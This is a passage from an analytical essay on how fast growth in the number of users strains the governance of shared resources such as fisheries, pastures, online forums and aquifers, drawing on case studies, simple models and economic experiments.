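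A special 1998 law created a marine reserve in which only residents may fish, and gave fishers, tour operators, conservationists and the park seats on a board that manages it by consensus. This design is much like what Ostrom recommends, but the law closed the islands to mainlanders without limiting residents tightly enough. When legal fishing for sea cucumbers resumed, the number of licence holders and vessels grew exponentially between 1999 and 2002, according to the Community Conservation Research Network (2017). By 2007 the register held 1,032 fishers, of whom 436 fished for sea cucumbers that season. Some of the others normally worked on tour boats or building sites. In 2001 the authorities had divided the quota equally among everyone on the register, active or not, and each share was so small that most fishers sold theirs.

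The board had trouble agreeing on catch limits, which the park then struggled to enforce. Fishers proposed high catches, scientists proposed low ones, and they settled on a figure through bargaining that Toral-Granda likens to an auction. The park's boats couldn't stop a vessel without a navy officer on board, and courts rarely punished offenders fully. Fishers took 8.3 million animals in 2002, when there was no quota, and 1.4 million in 2005. OpenChannels' *Galapagos clashes between fishers and managers jeopardize conservation efforts* reports that fishers sometimes used violence against conservation measures, and that soldiers from the mainland once had to end it.

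*The rocky path to sustainable fisheries management and conservation in the Galápagos* (2008) suggests that the islands lack many of the conditions that help common property succeed, which may explain why shared management did so badly here. One missing condition is a habit of making rules together. SESMAD, a database of environmental case studies at Dartmouth College, rates past collaboration among the islands' fishers as low and notes that they had hardly worked together on catches or size limits before the law required it. As with Maine's urchins, the rush began before there was any institution for it to break.

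The stock has been slow to recover. In *Overexploitation and More Than a Decade of Failed Management*, Ramírez-González, Moity and colleagues (2020) fitted the Schaefer model to surveys and catches from 2000 to 2019 and estimated $r$ at 0.02 a year. At that rate, even a small, unfished population takes about 35 years to double. They concluded that the fishery would not recover by 2030 even if nobody fished, and recommended extending a five-year ban that had begun in 2016. The authorities instead reopened the fishery in July 2021, and Galapagos Conservation Trust's *Global relevance* reports that 308 fishers took the whole quota of 600,000 in two weeks. Ramírez-González and colleagues had estimated the maximum sustainable yield at about 231,000 a year. Exceeding that figure for one year may not ruin a stock after several years of closure, but a depleted stock yields less than the maximum,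 so the margin for error was small. Galápagos Conservancy says that strict technical criteria informed the decision to allow another season in October 2023.

Chile also acted after a rush, with a better result. The loco is a large edible sea snail, and when export demand rose sharply in the 1970s, divers could move along the coast to harvest it. The government closed the fishery from 1989 to 1992. A 1991 law allowed organisations of small-scale fishers to apply for exclusive rights to particular stretches of seabed, and legal harvesting resumed after the closure. Because these rights were local and exclusive, fishers who left snails on the bottom could expect to harvest them later, whereas in the Galápagos any registered fisher could take a sea cucumber that another had left.

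### Lobster and groundfish in Maine

Two fisheries off Maine's coast share the same waters but have different rules, which allows a closer comparison. Lobster fishers there have traditionally claimed territories harbour by harbour and driven off intruders, much as Port Lameron's fishers do. Their customs also shaped the state's fishing restrictions. Dietz and colleagues report that lobster fishers find these rules credible and that very few break them. Regulators set the rules for cod and other groundfish from the top down, using models that fishers did not believe. Compliance was fairly low, fishers resisted stricter limits, and the inshore stocks declined.

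Dietz and colleagues think that the rules and the high compliance probably kept the lobster fishery from being destroyed, but that something else caused the steep rise in landings after 1986. Lobsters and cod also differ in how far they move, which affects how well a harbour can guard them. The comparison includes no count of fishers in either fishery, so it is better evidence about whether people obey rules they helped to make than about how many new users a boundary can keep out.

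### What separates the cases

The table sets out the cases side by side. Where it gives a single year, no comparable earlier count is available.

| Case | Users over time | Limit on entry | What the state did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Törbel | about 600 villagers when Netting studied it | villagers' own, from 1483 | accepted it | pasture productive for centuries |
| Maine lobster | no count | fishers' own, older than the boom | built its rules partly on theirs | fishery survived, landings rose |
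| Maine groundfish | no count | rules from above | imposed rules that fishers distrusted | inshore stocks degraded |
| Mawelle | 32 nets in 1933, 71 in 1945, 108 in 1966 | national cap, after growth had begun | left it unenforced, then registered more nets | incomes fell |
| Bodrum | about 400 fishers in 1983 | none | encouraged trawlers | fleet ran at a loss |
| Bay of Izmir | 1,800 fishers in 1983 | none | issued licences without limit | too many boats for the fish |
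| Galápagos | 1,032 registered fishers in 2007 | residents only, seven years after the rush began | enforced it weakly | stock depleted |
| Northern cod | 15,351 registered in Newfoundland in 1974, 35,080 in 1980 | most foreign fleets out from 1977 | licensed and subsidised its own fishers | closure in 1992 |
| Chilean loco | open to divers until the closure | exclusive local areas, after the closure | created and backed them | legal harvest resumed |

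Both communities that limited entry before demand surged kept their resource. But an old institution is not enough by itself. Mawelle's queue predated its boom and worked well throughout, but it set the order of turns without limiting how many people could join. Governments in the Galápagos and Newfoundland restricted outsiders but then let the number of insiders grow, while Törbel limited both.

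The state's conduct separates the successes from the failures even better than timing does. In every success in the table, the state accepted or supported a limit that the users could tolerate. At Mawelle and Bodrum and in Newfoundland, the state itself added users. Chile shows that a late limit can work if the state backs it and the stock can still recover. Yet government support may partly reflect how valuable the resource is. When the price of fish quadruples, a place in the queue becomes valuable enough for people to seek a politician's help in getting one, whereas few people would have bribed an official for summer grazing above Törbel.

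Ostrom found a similar pattern in a wider set of cases. She graded fourteen institutions or groups of institutions against her design principles. All six that she calls robust had clear boundaries, though she had drawn the principles from some of those six. Four of the five failures lacked clear boundaries. The fifth, an irrigation project in Sri Lanka, had them but met none of the other seven principles.

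Recovery after a rush of new users depends on what they have depleted. Mawelle's nets wore out after about five years, so a government that enforced a cap could have reduced their number without confiscating any. A fleet can shrink this way within a few years, but a sea cucumber population that doubles every 35 years recovers much more slowly.

Mawelle's villagers failed mainly because officials reversed a limit that was already working, not because new users entered too quickly. The number of nets took about ten years to double, which left villagers ample time to act, and they acted repeatedly. Faster entry would have given them fewer chances to petition.

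### Fairness to latecomers

Exclusion denies a living to anyone born in the wrong village or a generation too late, through no fault of their own, and the people who keep them out profit from it.

Some of Port Lameron's fishers defended their claim by citing family history. "I've fished here all my life. So did my father and his father", one told Davis. Others argued that they had learned over generations how much fishing their ground could sustain, while officials who visited occasionally had not. This second argument is stronger because it would also persuade people outside the family. But it supports asking newcomers to learn the rules, not excluding them permanently. Port Lameron let neighbours in when fish were plentiful, and Törbel's articles allowed outsiders to be admitted.

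The single-share owners at Mawelle had a different case. By 1945 the beach had so many nets that, by Alexander's figures, each extra share reduced the total return. A new net mostly took fish that an older one would have caught. People with enough money or influence to hold shares in several nets gained, while poorer owners sold theirs. Open entry therefore did little for poor latecomers, even though letting them in might have been a fair way to share the catch.

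The argument from history hardly works in the Galápagos. Residents had no older claim to sea cucumbers than the mainlanders did, since commercial fishing for them began only when the mainlanders arrived. The law limited fishing to residents, and it still does. *Galapagos New Marine Reserve Enforcement Focuses On Locals* (Portella 2022) reports 460 fishers in the original reserve, all of them residents as the law requires. The mainlanders had ruined their own fishery before they came, which is a reason to distrust a rush of new fishers but not a reason to reserve the remaining animals for people born on the islands.

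## How newcomers weaken shared norms

Port Lameron's fishers admitted neighbours in good years, and few communities can bar entry altogether. Someone then has to teach the newcomers how much each user may take. If newcomers arrive faster than they learn these norms, the users who know the norms can become a minority, even if none of them has changed their behaviour.

### A model of dilution

Suppose that the number of users grows at a rate $g$ a year and that all the growth comes from strangers who don't know the norms. Suppose also that strangers learn at a rate $a$, so the average newcomer takes $1/a$ years. The untaught share of all users, $u$, then changes by

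$$\frac{du}{dt} = g(1-u) - au.$$

Arrivals push the share up and learning pulls it down. The two balance at

$$u^* = \frac{g}{g+a}.$$

The table takes $a = 0.5$, which means that learning takes two years on average.

| Users double every | Untaught share settles at | If newcomers learn only from taught users |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years (2 percent growth a year) | 4% | 4% |
| five years | 22% | 28% |
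| two years | 41% | 69% |
| year | 58% | approaches 100% |
| month | 94% | approaches 100% |

This is an illustration, and the value of $a$ does not come from any real community. The formula assumes that growth never slows, that nobody leaves or forgets, and that no new user grew up with the rules as a member's child. The middle column also assumes, generously, that each newcomer learns at the same pace however many others arrive.

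The last column instead assumes that newcomers learn only by dealing with people who already know the norms. The learning rate then falls to $a(1-u)$, and the untaught share settles at $g/a$ as long as $g$ is smaller than $a$. If users double more often than about every 17 months, the taught share shrinks towards zero. Better teaching lowers the untaught share. If the average newcomer learned in a month, only about 5 percent of a community that doubled every year would be untaught.

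Newcomers also strain a shared resource by adding to the number of users, even if they all follow the norm. Suppose 100 users each take one unit a year, as their norm allows, while a user who hasn't been taught the norm takes two. The group doubles in a year, and by then about 81 of the 200 users are untaught. Together the 200 take about 281 units a year, 181 more than before. Ignorance of the norm accounts for 81 of the extra units, and the larger number of users accounts for the other 100. If the resource can sustain only 150 units a year, the community would need a stricter norm even if it taught every newcomer.

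### Why a norm can give way suddenly

Users who haven't been taught a norm can cause it to collapse even when they are a minority. *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1996) models a community in which some users restrain themselves, others overuse the resource, and enforcers both restrain themselves and punish every overuser. Enforcers lose something by punishing, and nobody punishes users who don't punish. Behaviour spreads when it brings above-average returns, presumably because people copy it.

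Let restrained users put in effort $x_l$ and overusers a larger effort $x_h$. A unit of effort brings in $A$ and costs $w$. Each of the $n$ users who punishes an overuser inflicts a loss of $\delta$. When overusers are still rare, overuse fails to pay if the enforcers' share of the community, $s$, satisfies

$$s > \frac{(x_h - x_l)(A - w)}{\delta n}.$$

The top of the fraction is the gain from overuse, and the bottom is what an overuser would lose if everybody punished. With enough enforcers, overusers fare badly and die out. Enforcers then lose almost nothing by punishing, because hardly anyone is left to punish, so they survive too. But a community of only overusers is also stable, because a lone enforcer would have everyone to punish and would deter nobody.

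Suppose a user gains 20 from overuse and would lose 100 if everyone punished them. Enforcers must then make up more than a fifth of the community to deter overuse. If 30 percent of taught users are enforcers and untaught users never punish, the norm holds until a third of all users are untaught. Just beyond that point, overusers gain more than they lose, even though nearly two-thirds of the community still know the rule. Under the dilution formula with $a = 0.5$, the untaught share passes a third if the number of users doubles in less than about 2.8 years.

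This calculation holds the 100 fixed as the group grows, so each person's disapproval hurts less in a larger group. If it hurt just as much, thirty enforcers would deter an overuser as well among 300 users as among 100. Sethi and Somanathan expect the total penalty to fall, because growth brings anonymity. They also expect growth to raise the price of the resource and lower wages, both of which make overuse more tempting. But extra users also thin out the catch, so there is less to gain from extra effort. They conclude that population growth will probably weaken the norm.

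Growth has almost no visible effect on behaviour as long as the enforcers' share stays above the threshold. Once the share falls below it, overuse spreads faster and faster. Reversing the change that caused the collapse doesn't bring the norm back, because the community has moved to the other stable state. If harvesting is profitable even when the resource is below its minimum viable level, the resource may die out too. The model doesn't let users change their rules or hire a guard when they see trouble coming, which Sethi and Somanathan name as a limitation.

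One historical example comes from the forests of Kumaun in northern India. Before the British conquest of 1815, nearly every forest there belonged to a village, and norms governed its use, sometimes backed by a village council. Between 1911 and 1917 the colonial government took over vast areas to manage timber for railways. Villagers protested and set huge fires. In 1925 the government gave way and opened the less valuable oak forests to all residents of Kumaun, whatever their village. Over the next five years people felled trees in forests that had belonged to neighbouring villages, at an unprecedented rate. The conservator of forests wrote in 1931 that the oak was "melting away in Kumaun like an iceberg on the equator".

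The people who felled the oaks lived nearby, knew the old customs, and had recognised the village boundaries for generations. The order of 1925 led them to cut the trees down simply by protecting them from punishment.

### Growing a group from two to twelve

Field cases rarely separate ignorance from numbers, because newcomers usually bring both. An experiment can. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. A player who picks $c$ when the lowest number in the group is $m$ earns, in dollars,

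$$0.20 + 0.20m - 0.10c.$$

Each player earns 90 cents if everyone picks 7 and 30 cents if everyone picks 1. But a player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 loses 30 cents, so picking 7 makes sense only for someone who trusts the whole group to do the same. In earlier experiments, pairs playing repeatedly usually settled on 7, while groups of eight or more always ended up at 1.

Weber first had five groups play with all 12 students from the start, and the lowest number chosen fell to 1 in every group. He then ran twelve sessions that started with two players and grew to 12 over 22 periods, nearly always by one person at a time. Everyone knew the schedule. In nine sessions, the waiting students sat in the room and saw the lowest number in every period. In the other three, they waited elsewhere and joined without knowing the earlier results.

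Groups often grew successfully when new players knew the group's history. Three of the nine groups that grew this way still had a minimum of 7 when they reached 12 players, which no group that started large had achieved. Three others had minimums of 3, 4 and 5 when they reached that size, and the last three had already fallen to 1. In all three groups whose new players did not know the history, the minimum was down to 1 by the time the group had eight players. At least six of the ten entrants in each of these groups picked a number below 7 on their first turn.

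The cleanest comparison is among the eight sessions that followed the same growth schedule. The five groups with informed entrants reached 12 players with minimums of 3, 1, 4, 7 and 7, while the three with uninformed entrants were all at 1. Since the groups grew at the same rate, the difference must come from the entrants' ignorance or from chance. Chance is hard to dismiss with so few groups, and Weber's test comparing whole sessions with informed and uninformed entrants gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.07. The entrants' ignorance may also have affected the older members, who knew the entrants were uninformed and so had reason to play safe.

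Group growth mattered even when everyone was informed. Across the twelve sessions, 24 of the 34 falls in the minimum came in a period when the group grew, and the pattern was similar with and without history. In one session, the group in effect learned a harmful norm about growth, as players came to expect the minimum to drop by one with each arrival and later lowered their own choices in anticipation.

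In a related experiment, Weber let one participant in each group manage how quickly it grew. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and the minimum dropped. Two started again more slowly and built groups of 12 with minimums of 6 and 7. So people don't necessarily see the need for slow growth until they have tried growing too fast.

### Four entrants at once, or one at a time

Nobody in Weber's game gains by letting the others down, whereas a fisher who takes more than the norm allows does gain, at least for a while. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014) added that temptation in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*. Their 252 students in Zurich played in sets of six for 36 periods. In each period, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common account, which the experimenters multiplied and split equally among the group. In a group of six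 the multiplier was 2, so each token in the account returned a third of a token to every member, including the giver. If all six gave everything, each would finish the period with 40 tokens, but each player earned more by giving nothing, whatever the others did.

After one period together, the two who had given most formed one group and the other four formed another, and the groups played separately for the next 13 periods. Over the first ten of these, the pairs gave 15.9 tokens on average and the foursomes 5.4. Then the foursome joined the pair. In 14 sets all four moved in period 15, and in another 14 sets one moved every second period, with the last in period 21. The entrants could see the past averages of both groups, but they lacked a recent habit of giving as much as the pair.

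| Average contribution, tokens out of 20 | Four at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, five periods before the announcement | 13.9 | 16.1 |
| Pair, three periods between announcement and entry | 10.0 | 15.5 |
| All six, periods 21 to 26 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| All six, periods 27 to 36 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Slow entry kept contributions about 70 percent higher in periods 21 to 26. The fast groups had been complete for six periods longer by then, but decay over that time does not explain the gap, because they gave only about 6 tokens even in their first six periods as a group of six. The differences after entry have p-values between 0.04 and 0.07 when each set counts as one observation, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. Slow entry only delayed the decline, and by the last ten periods even the slow groups were giving a third of what they had.

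The most interesting result is that contributions fell before anyone had moved. Pairs who learned that four people were about to arrive together cut their contributions by nearly 4 tokens, while pairs who expected one at a time hardly changed theirs. Neither larger numbers nor newcomers' ignorance can explain this drop, because no newcomer had arrived yet. It fits the suggestion by Ostrom and her co-authors that residents who feel threatened may stop restraining themselves.

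Newcomers who had entered one by one also gave more in periods 21 to 26 (8.9 tokens) than those who had entered together (4.8 tokens). Everyone who moved earned more than before. The original pair's earnings rose from 25.2 to 28.1 tokens a period with slow entry and fell slightly with fast entry.

In the last 14 sets, the members voted on how many people to admit. They admitted people at about the slow pace at first, then mostly stopped. The average group ended with 4.3 members, the most common size was three, and only three groups admitted everybody. Members gave 15.4 tokens each in groups of three and only 2.8 in groups of six, but this doesn't prove that size reduced giving, because the pairs that went on to admit everyone had already been giving less. Newcomers voted to admit someone 16 percent of the time, against 41 percent for the original members. Larger groups had a better multiplier,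 so stopping early reduced what groups could earn, and average earnings across the voting sets were no better than with fast entry.

Ranehill and colleagues think the pace of entry matters, even when the same six people end up together, because many people give if they expect others to give, and slow entry keeps those expectations in place for longer. They checked this with a simulation based on the measured habits of 140 people from an earlier study. In 1,000 runs, slow entry produced higher contributions than fast entry 579 times and lower ones 355 times, so a slow group could still easily do worse.

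Another coordination experiment, *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups*, compared a limit of one entrant per period with an entry exam. Both protected a well-coordinated group, but for different reasons. A community that can't limit how fast newcomers join might therefore protect itself somewhat by testing them first.

None of these players harvested anything that could run out. In the Zurich game, a bigger group even made the common account more productive, while another boat makes a fishery less productive. A real community could also suffer permanent damage if cooperation lapsed for a few seasons, whereas the students lost only some earnings. The games understate the danger of fast entry in these respects, but they probably also overstate it because the players could neither talk nor punish, and villagers can normally do both. Sethi and Somanathan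 cite experiments with a commons game in which people who could talk beforehand kept cooperation high, with or without punishment. Ranehill and colleagues cite other experiments in which punishment helped growing groups to cooperate.

### Marseille's fishers and the Catalans

Marseille's fishers could talk to each other, punish rule-breakers and take disputes to their own court. Since the Middle Ages their guild, the Prud'homie de pêche, had governed more than 20 miles of coast. In *Managing the Fishery Commons at Marseille*, Grisel (2019) uses archival records to reconstruct how it worked. Every year after Christmas the fishers elected four of their own as judges, who proposed rules for a vote and heard disputes each Sunday after mass. A fisher with a complaint put two coins in a box to summon his opponent for the next Sunday. The judges decided on the spot, and nobody could appeal to the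 royal courts. Grisel finds all eight of Ostrom's design principles in the guild.

Fishers from Catalonia began to settle on the southern side of the port in the 1720s. They fished with long lines carrying many hooks, which were smaller than the guild allowed, so they caught younger fish. Their boats were narrower and faster than the local ones. They fished on Sundays, refused to pay the guild's tax on fish sales and ignored its court.

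The influx was modest. Notaries' records show 39 Catalan fishermen arriving between 1722 and 1792. The guild claimed in 1787 that there were 812 in 102 boats, a figure Grisel considers exaggerated for political ends. Port records from 1816 to 1818 list 22 Catalan boats with 115 crew and 141 local boats with 683, so after about a century the Catalans made up roughly 14 percent of the crews.

At that pace, the dilution formula predicts that almost everyone would be taught the norms. Slow learning is a poor explanation for Marseille, although Grisel builds on a warning by Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), that migrants may distrust others and be slow to learn norms that took a long time to form. Of the 117 fishermen the police listed in the Catalan community in 1826, 83 were natives of the city and had had their whole lives to learn the rules. According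 to the guild, the Catalans even admitted that they owed the tax, and still did not pay it.

The Catalans could refuse because the guild punished people mainly through ostracism and loss of standing, which meant little to those who lived in a separate community. In 1735 the guild tried to have the Crown force them to use local boats and nets, hoping that the expense would stop them fishing with long lines. When that failed, it tried to bring them under its own rules. The king's council issued five decisions between 1738 and 1786 on the guild's powers over them. Meanwhile, the city had come to like their fish. In 1790 the city council credited them with fifty years of better fish supply and declared that the guild couldn't govern people who were "necessarily their rivals". A law of December 1790 placed the Catalans under the guild and gave them equal rights in it, but they were still breaking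 its rules in 1817.

The locals' behavior changed as well. Some sold sardines to the Catalans as bait, and when the guild tried to ban the trade, its members objected. The guild later spent 8,000 livres on gear for local fishers who wanted to take up long lines themselves. Grisel suggests that others may have turned to destructive dragnets to keep up. If so, the damage spread from the newcomers to people who knew the rules, much as in Sethi and Somanathan's model.

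Two things weaken the case. First, the guild was already in poor shape when the Catalans came. It owed 327,789 livres in 1726, largely from the costs and lawsuits of its giant tuna traps, and plague had struck the port between 1720 and 1722. Second, there is much less evidence that fish became scarcer than that the guild lost its authority. The guild blamed small hooks for the scarcity, the Catalans blamed dragnets, and both had a stake in the dispute. Even so, a small number of newcomers, arriving slowly, were able to defy an institution that had lasted for centuries once they were outside its control and the state wavered.

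### Migrants on the reefs of North Sulawesi

Migrants on the coast of North Sulawesi, Indonesia, seem to have fitted in better. Kramer, Simanjuntak and Liese (2002), in *Migration and Fishing in Indonesian Coastal Villages*, surveyed 600 fishing households in the district of Minahasa. Migration accounted for at least a quarter of population growth over the previous decade, and every group of fishers reported that inshore fishing had become less productive. These findings alone do not show that careless newcomers were damaging the reefs.

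Cassels, Curran and Kramer (2005), in *Do Migrants Degrade Coastal Environments?*, compared migrant and non-migrant families in coastal villages of the province. The two groups differed less in destructive fishing, technology and investment than earlier theories had predicted. The circumstances and timing of assimilation seemed to matter more than being a migrant. A review article, *Forest Restoration in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, adds that people who arrive in coastal Indonesia through marriage fish more sustainably than other migrants. That makes sense, since a new son-in-law has relatives who can teach him the norms and hold him to them. In the formula, he has a high $a$, and unlike the Catalans, he can be punished.

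So ignorance does not seem to explain much of the pressure on these reefs, but the number of people fishing might. A migrant who fishes exactly as his neighbours do still adds to that number, and we would expect catches to fall in every group, as they have, if too many people were fishing. A village with this problem needs lower limits for everybody, and teaching migrants the local rules would do little to help.

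However, families can come to resemble each other because the migrants have learned the local norms or, less comfortably, because the locals have dropped those norms and copied the migrants, as some did in Marseille. Comparing families after the migrants have settled doesn't show which happened. The finding about marriage favours the first explanation but isn't conclusive.

### Usenet and Reddit

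Online communities grow much faster than fishing villages, so they illustrate the lower rows of the table. Users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, associated September with new students who didn't yet know the customs. Boing Boing (2015) recounts that in 1993 the internet provider AOL began giving its customers access to Usenet, and so many beginners arrived that it felt like September all the time. Users came to call the period that followed the "Eternal September".

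The dilution formula fits the story. After a single burst of arrivals, the share of untaught users falls steadily as people learn, while under constant growth it settles at a high level. But the story rests largely on the memories of people who were there first. One of them, Fischer, said in the same article that his picture of an enlightened early Usenet was "mostly heavy rose-tinting and confirmation bias". Without measurements from before and after, nobody can say how much of the decline was real.

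Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill, in *Surviving an “Eternal September”* (2016), interviewed participants in NoSleep, a horror fiction forum on Reddit whose membership rose suddenly, massively and for a sustained period. By their account, the forum survived "without major incident". In a blog post of the same title, Kiene and Hill report that participants credited tools that let any reader report a post that broke the rules or vote on it, which made it easy to deal with disruptive people.

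NoSleep might simply have been lucky, and people who stayed in a forum are likely to speak well of it. A later study eases both concerns somewhat. Kiene and Hill explain in *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an “Eternal September”* that Lin and colleagues (2017) used data instead of interviews to analyse several Reddit forums that had gone through similar surges. These forums also appear to have kept their identities, with the help of strong moderation and voting.

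This is the best evidence that very fast entry need not destroy a community's norms. It also shows a way around the formula. Reports and votes limit the harm newcomers can do, even if they learn the norms slowly, and since every reader can use these tools, the number of potential enforcers grows with the crowd. Newcomers vote too, so the tools protect the old norms only if enough voters share those norms or moderators step in.

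Fishers would find forum moderation hard to copy. A moderator can see every post and delete a bad one in seconds, leaving the forum much as it was, but a fishing community usually learns of an illegal catch after the fish are dead, if at all.

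## How monitoring and rule-making fall behind, with evidence from groundwater

Pumping from an aquifer (water-bearing sand, gravel or rock underground) is harder to monitor than fishing from a village harbour, where people can count the boats. The wells are on private land, and nobody can see how much each user takes or how much water is left. Users have to measure pumping before they can punish anyone for taking too much. They also have to agree on limits, and people may drill new wells while they argue.

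### Why groundwater is hard to govern

Rain and rivers refill an aquifer. Its users can pump out as much water as arrives in an average year, called the safe yield, without running it down. If they pump more, the water level falls. Ostrom explains in *Governing the Commons* how this can cause lasting damage. Drained sand and gravel may compact and hold less water afterwards, and near a coast, seawater seeps in once the water level drops below sea level.

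These effects appear late. In the West Basin, one of several aquifers under the Los Angeles area, pumping exceeded the safe yield from 1920, but coastal wells did not begin to turn saltier until the early 1940s. Many owners still thought the problem was local until a 1944 survey found no natural barrier in the basin that would stop the seawater.

A pumper's own well is a poor guide to the whole aquifer. Jasechko, Seybold and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally*, compared trends in about 170,000 monitoring wells and found that they often differ substantially between wells. A farmer whose water level is steady may be pumping from an aquifer where levels are falling nearly everywhere else.

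Owners who limit their groundwater pumping gain as little as herders who limit their herds on Hardin's pasture, because heavy pumping forces every owner to lift water further and a neighbour may take whatever one owner leaves in the ground.

### How far a fixed number of inspections stretches

Suppose that officials make $M$ inspections a year among $N$ users, whom they pick at random, and that an inspection always reveals cheating. A cheat gains $b$ a year and pays a penalty $F$ if caught. The chance of an inspection is $M/N$, so cheating doesn't pay as long as $MF/N$ is at least $b$, or

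$$N \le \frac{MF}{b}.$$

With 100 inspections a year and a penalty of 20 times the gain, the limit is 2,000 users. A community that starts with 250 reaches it after three doublings.

| Users | Chance of inspection in a year | Expected penalty per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40% | $8 |
| 500 | 20% | $4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | $2 |
| 2,000 | 5% | $1 |
| 4,000 | 2.5% | 50 cents |

The number of users takes about a century to double three times if it grows by 2 percent a year, fifteen years if it doubles every five years, and three years if it doubles annually. Doubling either the number of inspections or the penalty allows for one more doubling of users. Penalties can't keep rising, because a farmer can't pay more than he owns. If growth continues, the number of inspections eventually has to double as often as the number of users.

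In this calculation, everyone obeys until the community passes 2,000 users, and then everyone has a reason to cheat. Real users gain different amounts and can only guess the odds, so compliance would probably decline more gradually. The formula also leaves out how quickly punishment follows, which *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* describes as affecting deterrence, along with how likely and how severe the punishment is. People learn about enforcement partly by seeing others punished, and new users have seen less of this than long-time users.

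### When punishments run short

Officials may detect every violation and still lack the time or money to punish them all. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) show in *The dynamics of deterrence* that a community in this position can have two stable states, one with few violations and one with many.

Kleiman gives a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a 2009 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. Obeying a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authority can punish only one person per round. If only one of them breaks the rule, he is certain to pay $15, so he would rather obey. If both break it, each has an even chance of paying, which costs $7.50 on average, so both would rather break it. If the authority could punish two people per round, both would obey and it would punish nobody.

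The same reasoning applies to larger groups. With $P$ punishments a year and $V$ violators, breaking the rule is worthwhile once $V$ exceeds $PF/b$. Suppose officials can punish five people a year, again with a penalty of 20 times the gain. Breaking the rule is then worthwhile once more than 100 people are doing it. In a community of 80, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if everyone did it. In a community of 250, more than two-fifths would have to break the rule at the same time, but in a community of 2,000, just over one in twenty would be enough.

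Growth therefore makes good behaviour more fragile, even though a well-behaved community of any size can stay that way. Newcomers can easily be the first to break the rules. If the number of users grows from 250 to 500 in a year and half the newcomers overpump because nobody has told them the limit, 125 people are breaking the rule. Long-standing members who know the limit then gain by ignoring it too.

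Kleiman's remedy is to announce the order in which violators will be punished. If Al knows that he comes first, he obeys. Bob is then the only possible violator, so he obeys as well. The authority can extend the list to any number of people, because nobody wants to be the first to break the rule. In a larger group, it can start with a few offenders, bring them under control and then use the freed capacity on the next few. According to the abstract of Kleiman and Kilmer's article, reprinted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), this approach needs less punishment than random enforcement, especially if warnings come first.

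This remedy works when the authority can punish only a few users at a time, but it helps much less when the authority can inspect only a few. A user who obeys doesn't need punishing, so the authority can deal with someone else. But if his well has no meter, officials still have to inspect it the next year, because they can't otherwise tell whether he is obeying.

Starting early helps in either case. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) finds that enforcement has more effect before an illicit market grows than after.

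### When a licence is worth too little to lose

So far we have assumed that the penalty stays the same as the group grows. *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2009) considers a government whose harshest punishment is to take away the right to harvest. That right is worth less when more people share the same safe catch, so the harshest penalty shrinks as the group grows.

In their model, each licensed harvester may spend a share $l$ of working time on the resource, and a cheat spends all of it there. Let $\pi$ be the yearly profit from harvesting full time, beyond what the person could earn elsewhere. A cheat gains an extra $(1-l)\pi$ a year. An honest harvester earns $l\pi$ a year, which makes the licence worth $l\pi/d$, where $d$ is the rate at which the harvester discounts the future, including the chance of dying. If officials catch a cheat with probability $\rho$ a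 year, cheating doesn't pay when

$$\rho\,\frac{l\pi}{d} \ge (1-l)\pi, \quad\text{or}\quad l \ge \frac{d}{d+\rho}.$$

The government can't enforce an allowance smaller than this, because a licence would then be worth too little for anyone to fear losing it.

If a fish stock has a growth rate of 0.2 a year and each full-time harvester takes 0.1 percent of the stock annually, 100 people working full time take the maximum sustainable yield, and 200 eventually empty the waters. If $\rho$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.1, the smallest enforceable allowance is a quarter of full time. With 400 licence holders, the government can hold total effort to the equivalent of 100 full-time harvesters, which gives the maximum sustainable yield. With 800, it can't hold effort below the equivalent of 200, which eventually leaves no fish. Control fails somewhat before there are 800 licence holders, because harvesting becomes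 unprofitable while some fish remain, and the licence then has no value. Copeland and Taylor call this de facto open access, since the rules still exist but have no effect.

In this example, the chance of catching a cheat stays at 30 percent however many harvesters there are. The government has in effect hired enough monitors to keep up with entry, but it still loses control by the time the number of harvesters has doubled. Harvesters who expect to move on soon are even harder to control, because they care less about keeping a licence. Raising $d$ from 0.1 to 0.6 lowers the limit from 800 licence holders to 300.

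A government may also have good reason not to monitor. Copeland and Taylor show that when there are far more harvesters than a government could control, the first few monitors it hires cost money and achieve nothing. Better harvesting technology has the same effect as more harvesters, so monitoring technology has to improve at least as fast.

Two fisheries on Canada's Pacific coast fit the argument. Foreign demand and better gear put both abalone and geoducks (large burrowing clams) under pressure in the late 1970s, and Canada introduced individual quotas for each. Abalone live in shallow water along remote shores, where they are easy to poach. Poaching was considerable, and the fishery collapsed and closed in 1990. Geoducks live as deep as 300 feet, and harvesting them requires pressure hoses and divers with an air supply from the surface. The industry paid for much of the monitoring, and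 the quotas held. Other factors may also have helped the geoducks survive, but the cost of monitoring clearly differed between the two fisheries.

In the model, population growth can also help protect a resource, because more people may raise its local price, which makes a licence more valuable and rules easier to enforce. Copeland and Taylor prove this only for a small increase in population, starting from a resource at the threshold where control becomes possible, and only if buyers don't cut back much as the price rises. They connect it with work by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, who argue that growth in population and income may have helped India's communal forests recover between 1971 and 1999. In a country that sells at world prices, more harvesters don't raise the price, so population growth only makes control harder.

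In the model, the harshest penalty the government can impose on someone who cheats is to stop him from harvesting. If it could also take part of his other income, it could enforce some limit in every case, but nearly all the profit would still disappear where control is hardest. Although an aquifer doesn't reproduce as fish do, a right to pump from it loses value in the same way when more people share it.

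### Users who watch each other

Both sets of calculations assume that monitoring comes from outside the group. Ostrom's fourth design principle is that the monitors are users themselves or answer to them. If every user checks on others $m$ times a year, a group of $N$ users makes $mN$ checks, and the condition for deterrence becomes

$$mF \ge b.$$

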